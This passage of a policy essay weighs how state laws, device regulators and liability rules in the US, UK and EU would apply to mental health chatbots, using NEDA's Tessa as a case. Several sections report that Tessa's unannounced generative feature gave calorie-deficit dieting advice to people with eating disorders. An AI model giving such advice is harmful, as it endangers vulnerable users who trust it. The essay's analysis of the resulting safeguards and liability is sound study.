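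One reply to the charge of self-interest is that therapists aren't short of patients. The Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026) reports that around half of people in England with common mental health problems get treatment, and most of those get medication rather than therapy. A chatbot that served people who go untreated would take few patients away from therapists. This is a good reply, but it weakens the advice to see a therapist, which is little use to people who can't get one.

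Funding more therapists would not persuade everyone to give up chatbots, because some people prefer them. Mind surveyed people who had used a chatbot instead of formal support such as a doctor or counsellor. Only 18% said they could not access formal support, while 31% said they preferred AI. BACP's argument that young people turn to AI because they can't get help is therefore probably true of only some of them.

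Practitioners can also reply that they use AI themselves. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) surveyed 1,077 people and found that about 30% used generative AI at work daily or weekly. This shows that they aren't hostile to the technology. But they mostly used it to look things up, which doesn't threaten anyone's job, so they can welcome software that saves them time and still oppose software that competes with them.

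Two facts suggest that the professional bodies are doing more than protecting jobs. Samaritans, whose listeners are unpaid, takes much the same view of crises as the paid professions, although it too has a service to protect. The American Psychological Association has asked for trials comparing chatbots with existing treatments once there is evidence that chatbots work and do no harm. Such a trial could show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, so a profession interested only in protecting jobs would have little reason to ask for one. But strict demands for evidence can also delay a competitor, so each recommendation still has to be judged separately.

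### Evidence and caution

| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Test before release and keep reading conversations | Strong evidence. Reviewers found many faults in Tessa's transcripts, and harmful replies became much more common between two versions of GPT-5. |
| Don't leave a chatbot alone with someone in crisis | Some evidence and a good deal of caution. Models often leave out needed steps, but nobody has compared them with trained responders at noticing danger. |
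| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Mainly an ethical argument. In experiments, disclosure made replies seem somewhat less compassionate. |
| Use chatbots only alongside therapy | Mostly caution. Nearly three quarters of Therabot's users had no other treatment, and users improved on average. |
| Limit a chatbot's memory | Caution. Psychologists report dependent patients, but this doesn't show that a shorter memory would help them. |

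Caution about using chatbots in crises is reasonable because a mistake can be fatal and a service can keep a person on duty while researchers gather evidence. Limiting chatbots to people in therapy is harder to justify. That limit suits general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed as treatment, but a better rule for purpose-built tools would require trained staff who can step in, whether or not the user has a therapist.

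## What the law now requires

States can fine a charity over its chatbot, whereas a professional association can only advise it. US states began passing laws on mental health chatbots in 2025, two years after NEDA withdrew Tessa. Congress had passed none by late October 2026, according to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that states had introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care that year but signed only 29 into law.

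Six laws from 2025 cover the main approaches.

| Law | What it regulates | Penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy offered to the public, including through AI | Up to $10,000 per violation | State licensing department |
| Nevada | AI that provides, or claims to provide, professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation | State health division |
| Utah | Generative mental health chatbots | Up to $2,500 per violation | Consumer protection division |
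| New York | AI companions | Up to $15,000 per day | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone injured by a violation |
| California, AB 489 | AI that implies a licensed person is giving the advice | Injunctions and other existing licensing remedies | Health licensing boards |

None of the six laws exempts charities. Utah's applies to a "supplier", a term from its consumer sales law, so a charity that gives a chatbot away might argue that it isn't one. All six came too late to apply to Tessa, but testing them against its case shows how they would apply to a similar one in the future.

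### Was Tessa therapy?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, which is broad enough to include a course that uses cognitive behavioural techniques to reduce worries about weight. The ban could also apply to both organisations behind Tessa, since the vendor, Cass, provided it and NEDA advertised it.

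NEDA's best defence would have been the exemption for self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A printed workbook of Tessa's eight lessons would clearly qualify, and the scripted chatbot probably would too. The generative feature is harder to call "materials", because it answered personal questions about weight. But NEDA described Tessa as a wellness chatbot, not therapy, so it might have avoided a fine even for the calorie targets.

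Illinois also exempts peer support, which it defines as support from "individuals with lived experience" of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use. NEDA's recovered volunteers could therefore have continued their work without a licence, but the exemption would not cover a chatbot doing the same work because it has no lived experience.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has two main prohibitions. A company may not state or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as professional care if a person did it. Professional care includes work to prevent mental illness that licensed providers typically do.

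Nevada's law might have banned the scripted version of Tessa, which had been tested in a randomised trial, because its course was designed to prevent eating disorders. That would depend on whether a human would have needed a licence to teach the same course, and on whether Tessa counted as AI, which Nevada defines as a system that infers from its inputs what to produce. A fixed script arguably infers nothing, but the vendor's tone algorithm did make inferences. The generative feature, which gave the dieting advice, was certainly AI. Considered separately, it would be easier to defend than the scripted course, because nobody had specifically programmed it to treat or prevent anything.

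Nevada's self-help exception would have been less useful to NEDA than Illinois's. Nevada's exception protects advertisements and statements about self-help products, but doesn't clearly protect offering one.

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont also restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). In Maine, offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice. Rhode Island's law closely follows the one in Illinois, but accounts differ on whether it took effect in June 2026 or will take effect in January 2027. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the same five states plus Illinois and Nevada.

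That total overstates the number of real bans. Tennessee prohibits only advertising or presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a similar law in Idaho. A company can comply with a rule like this by changing its website without changing the chatbot.

### Utah's line between scripted and generative

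Utah permits but regulates mental health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist. It applies only if the supplier has presented the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law excludes products that only give scripted output or only analyse what users write in order to connect them with a human therapist.

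This law would not have covered Tessa at launch, but it probably would have once Cass switched on the generative feature. Someone with an eating disorder who found the chatbot on NEDA's website could reasonably have believed that it would help her manage her illness. But NEDA says it didn't know about the upgrade, so it would not have known that the law now applied.

The compulsory duties would not have stopped the dieting advice, because a chatbot can meet them all and still recommend a deficit of 1,000 calories a day. A supplier must tell users that they are talking to AI before they start, again when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. It may not sell users' messages or health information, and may share them only in limited circumstances. It also may not use the messages to choose advertisements for other products.

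The safety rules in Utah's law are optional. A supplier that files a written safety policy with the state, keeps records and follows the policy gains a defence against certain claims under the professional licensing law. The policy must state the chatbot's purpose and limits and describe how licensed therapists take part in developing it. It must also cover testing before launch and regularly afterwards, a way for users to report harm, and a real-time response to acute danger.

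If Cass had filed and followed such a policy, it would have had to keep testing Tessa after the upgrade. But Utah requires this only of suppliers that want the defence, and a company that expects no such claims has little reason to file one.

The required standard is also hard to meet honestly. Testing must aim to show that the chatbot's replies pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. No trial described so far has compared the two, and therapy is the wrong comparison for people who would otherwise get no help.

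### Was it a companion?

New York and California regulate chatbots that people may treat as friends. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

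New York's law would probably not have covered Tessa, because the chatbot's developers designed it to teach rather than to simulate a relationship. Tessa did come close to the law's definition, though. Its lessons asked users, unprompted, when they had felt best about their bodies, and the course continued for about a month.

California's definition is broader. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever their makers intended. The scripted Tessa was barely adaptive. The generative version might have qualified if it could sustain a relationship over several conversations, but the published exchanges don't show that it could. California's exemption for bots used only for customer service would hardly cover a course on body image.

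Even if both laws had applied to Tessa, it already had most of what they would have required. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. California's rule is similar, and Tessa's crisis module did roughly this. New York defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, so a user who wrote that she planned to skip dinner would probably not have triggered the duty.

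Neither law requires a hand-off, so an operator can comply by displaying the 988 number. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but operators will count how many times they displayed a referral, not how many people reached anyone. The number of users who pressed the button to call would be more useful, and an operator could often record it without identifying them.

New York also requires AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human. AGORA's copy of the bill, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), says the reminder must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours during a long one. Penalties go into a suicide prevention fund.

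At least eleven states had companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The newest laws focus on children. California's SB 1119, passed in September 2026, requires independent child safety audits and lets children sue if they suffer actual harm (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). On 28 October, New York enacted a law, effective January 2027, that bars companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. A court could order a company that breaks it to pay damages, shut the chatbot down and destroy data (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

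These laws are meant to protect users like the 11-year-olds who wrote to NEDA, but the laws would apply to a charity's chatbot only if it counted as a companion.

States can also use their ordinary consumer protection laws. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Such a claim doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a therapist or a companion. In Tessa's case, a state might have argued that NEDA, an eating disorder charity, misled users by putting its name on a chatbot that then gave advice dangerous to people with eating disorders. NEDA didn't know about the upgrade, so deliberate deception would have been hard to prove, but many such laws don't require intent.

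### Implying a licence

California's other 2025 law, the Legislature's *Health care professions*, prohibits AI products from using terms that imply that a licensed human professional is providing the advice or care. It applies to those who develop or deploy the system, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date. To prepare, the Medical Board of California planned a newsletter notice and, if needed, a new enforcement code, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

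This rule sensibly bars chatbots from calling themselves "Dr" or "licensed counsellor", but it would not have applied to Tessa before or after the upgrade, because NEDA had presented Tessa as a chatbot and not as a clinician. The rule also doesn't cover the trust that comes from a charity's name, which was probably a better reason to believe Tessa than any title would have been.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

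US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, says, for example, that a claim to treat anorexia goes beyond general wellness.

The same software can therefore be a device or not, depending on the claims made for it. NEDA described Tessa both as preventing eating disorders, which makes it look like a device, and as teaching coping skills, which makes it look like a wellness product. In practice, the FDA would probably not have acted against Tessa, because in April 2020 it relaxed its requirements for low-risk digital products for psychiatric conditions, a pandemic policy that lasted until late 2023.

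Unlike the state laws, device regulation includes a form of change control. The maker of an FDA-cleared device needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Adding a generative feature to a scripted eating disorder course would surely qualify. If Tessa had been a cleared device, Cass would have needed the FDA's permission for the upgrade, whether or not it told NEDA.

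On 6 November 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee on generative AI therapy devices. At that time, the agency had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression, then harder cases, such as a version sold without a prescription and one for children. Members thought the devices might help people who cannot get a therapist, but they wanted human involvement, emergency plans and monitoring after launch.

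The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA. In December 2025 the agency announced a pilot called TEMPO, under which it may waive some requirements for digital devices while their makers collect data on patients. The pilot includes behavioural health, among other areas. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products. Neither step set specific rules for generative therapy chatbots.

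Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether a product is a medical device depends on its purpose and on how much the software does. A page of static advice is not a device, but software that processes a person's answers to treat or prevent an illness may be. Limbic's referral chatbot is certified in class IIa, which requires an outside body to assess it, whereas makers of products in the lowest class can generally declare their own compliance. Tessa would probably have been a device in Britain if its makers had claimed that it prevented eating disorders.

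The European Union also looks first at what the maker intends the software to do. Its medical device rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and makers must tell the assessing body about significant changes. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also treats AI in devices that need outside assessment as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk AI in these devices do not yet apply.

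### Who answers for a chatbot's words?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a chatbot's bad advice about a plane ticket. Jake Moffatt was travelling after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. But the chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that excluded completed travel from the discount, and Air Canada refused the refund.

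Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

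To win on that basis, a claimant has to show that the organisation owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on the information and suffered a loss. For example, someone with anorexia who relapsed after following Tessa's calorie target would have to show all of this.

1. **Duty.** NEDA offered help to people with eating disorders, so it could foresee that they would use the chatbot. That it charged nothing weakens the comparison with an airline, but courts take physical injury more seriously than the price of a ticket.
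2. **Misleading information.** The advice might have been acceptable for someone else. The claimant would argue that it was misleading on a website for people with eating disorders.
3. **Carelessness.** NEDA would reply that it couldn't have known about a feature nobody had told it about. The claimant would answer that the earlier complaint about snacks should have alerted it.
4. **Reliance.** People reasonably trust an eating disorder charity on eating. A warning to consult a professional would help NEDA, though probably not decisively.
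5. **Loss.** Moffatt could calculate the loss by subtracting one fare from another. A relapse has many possible causes, and the claimant would have to prove that Tessa's advice was one of them.

The people who published their exchanges with Tessa would have had no such claim, because they didn't follow the advice.

*Moffatt* does not bind any other court, even in British Columbia. American courts have also protected publishers of bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their case against its publisher. NEDA could have argued that Tessa's lessons were also just information. That would be a good defence of a script that everyone receives, but a weaker one for a reply written to one person who has just described her illness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against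 the companion service Character.AI go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

A user could sue the vendor as well as the charity. The charity might recover its losses from the vendor, but NEDA's claim against Cass would have depended on a contract whose terms they disputed. *Moffatt* makes it unlikely that a charity could escape liability just by blaming the software. It is less helpful on how to divide liability between two organisations, because Air Canada was the only defendant.

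A revised EU directive on product liability will clarify vendors' liability for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Manufacturers can be liable for defects they introduce through later updates, which would cover an upgrade like Tessa's.

### Closing a line remains legal

None of these laws would have stopped NEDA from closing its helpline. The bans limit what an organisation may offer in place of its staff, but an organisation can still dismiss its staff and offer nothing. The companion laws require chatbots to refer people to crisis services but don't require anyone to keep those services open.

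Nevada comes closest to banning the replacement of human staff with AI. Its public schools may not use AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The ban applies whatever the software is called, so it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot counts as a companion. But a school that can't afford a counsellor may still go without one.

Illinois said when it announced its ban that the law would also protect "the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025). This protection would have done little for NEDA's associates and volunteers, because their work didn't require a licence.

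A new California law, AB 1979, could matter more to licensed staff. It bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to a licensed professional and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). That might help therapists in disputes like the one over Kaiser's online triage, but only if the regulator counts triage as a function reserved to them and a questionnaire with fixed scoring as AI.

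No state law described here requires an organisation to give several months' notice before closing a helpline and to have a written agreement with another service to take the callers. A legislature could hardly force a charity to run a helpline forever, but it could impose these requirements, at least on organisations that receive public money.

### Prohibition or conditional permission

California's legislature tried to follow Illinois in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its bill, SB 903, on 30 September. The bill had passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Mental health professionals* (2026). It would have banned AI therapy and limited how professionals could use AI. Software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, for example, but a professional would have had to interpret the result. Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions,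 including the requirement that professionals approve routine screening results, and invited legislators to try again.

One argument for prohibition is that it is hard to tell whether a therapy chatbot is safe. Harmful replies can be rare, an update can change how often they occur, and users may not recognise them. A regulator has to keep testing any chatbots it permits, while enforcing a ban only requires finding them. A ban also puts the burden on companies to produce good evidence before legislators change their minds.

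Supporters of a ban accept that many people can't get the help they need, but a ban doesn't address the shortage of care. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Mental health professionals* (2026) attributed the spread of AI tools partly to an overburdened system.

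Opponents argue that bans take away help that works. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* warned that the state could deny its residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". This overstates the evidence, since staff checked the conversations in the Therabot trial. But Illinois forbids licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients even under close supervision. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states", which could rule out software that alerts a therapist to a suicidal patient.

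Bans may also send people to worse chatbots. Nevada's ban covers only systems specifically programmed for mental health care, so it leaves out general-purpose chatbots. People in Illinois could still open ChatGPT, but AP reported in 2025 that those who tried to download Ash, the mental health chatbot, instead saw a message urging them to email their legislators.

In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, Ash gave harmful replies to 8.4% of eating disorder prompts and GPT-5 to 18%. If 1,000 people each sent Ash one such prompt, 84 would get a harmful reply. If a ban led 600 of those people to ask GPT-5 instead and 400 to stop using chatbots, 108 would get a harmful reply. On these figures, a ban reduces the number of harmful replies only if more than half the users stop using chatbots. But most of the researchers worked for Ash's maker, and general-purpose models have improved since GPT-5. If those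 models became as safe as Ash, a ban would reduce the number of harmful replies even if only a few people stopped using chatbots, though some of those people would also lose useful replies.

Conditional permission is the better policy if the conditions are about safety. Most of Utah's compulsory rules aren't about safety, but its optional list is a good start. A state could require testing, monitoring and a response to acute danger for any chatbot offered to people seeking mental health help. It could also require vendors to notify the state and their clients before adding a generative feature, so that a scripted product couldn't become a generative one without their knowledge.

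The conditions for generative therapy chatbots should include trained staff who can read conversations and step in. Small charities would struggle to pay for this, and some would have to go without one. Under these rules, NEDA could have kept the scripted Body Positive course, but Cass could not have switched on the question-and-answer feature without telling NEDA and making sure someone was watching it.
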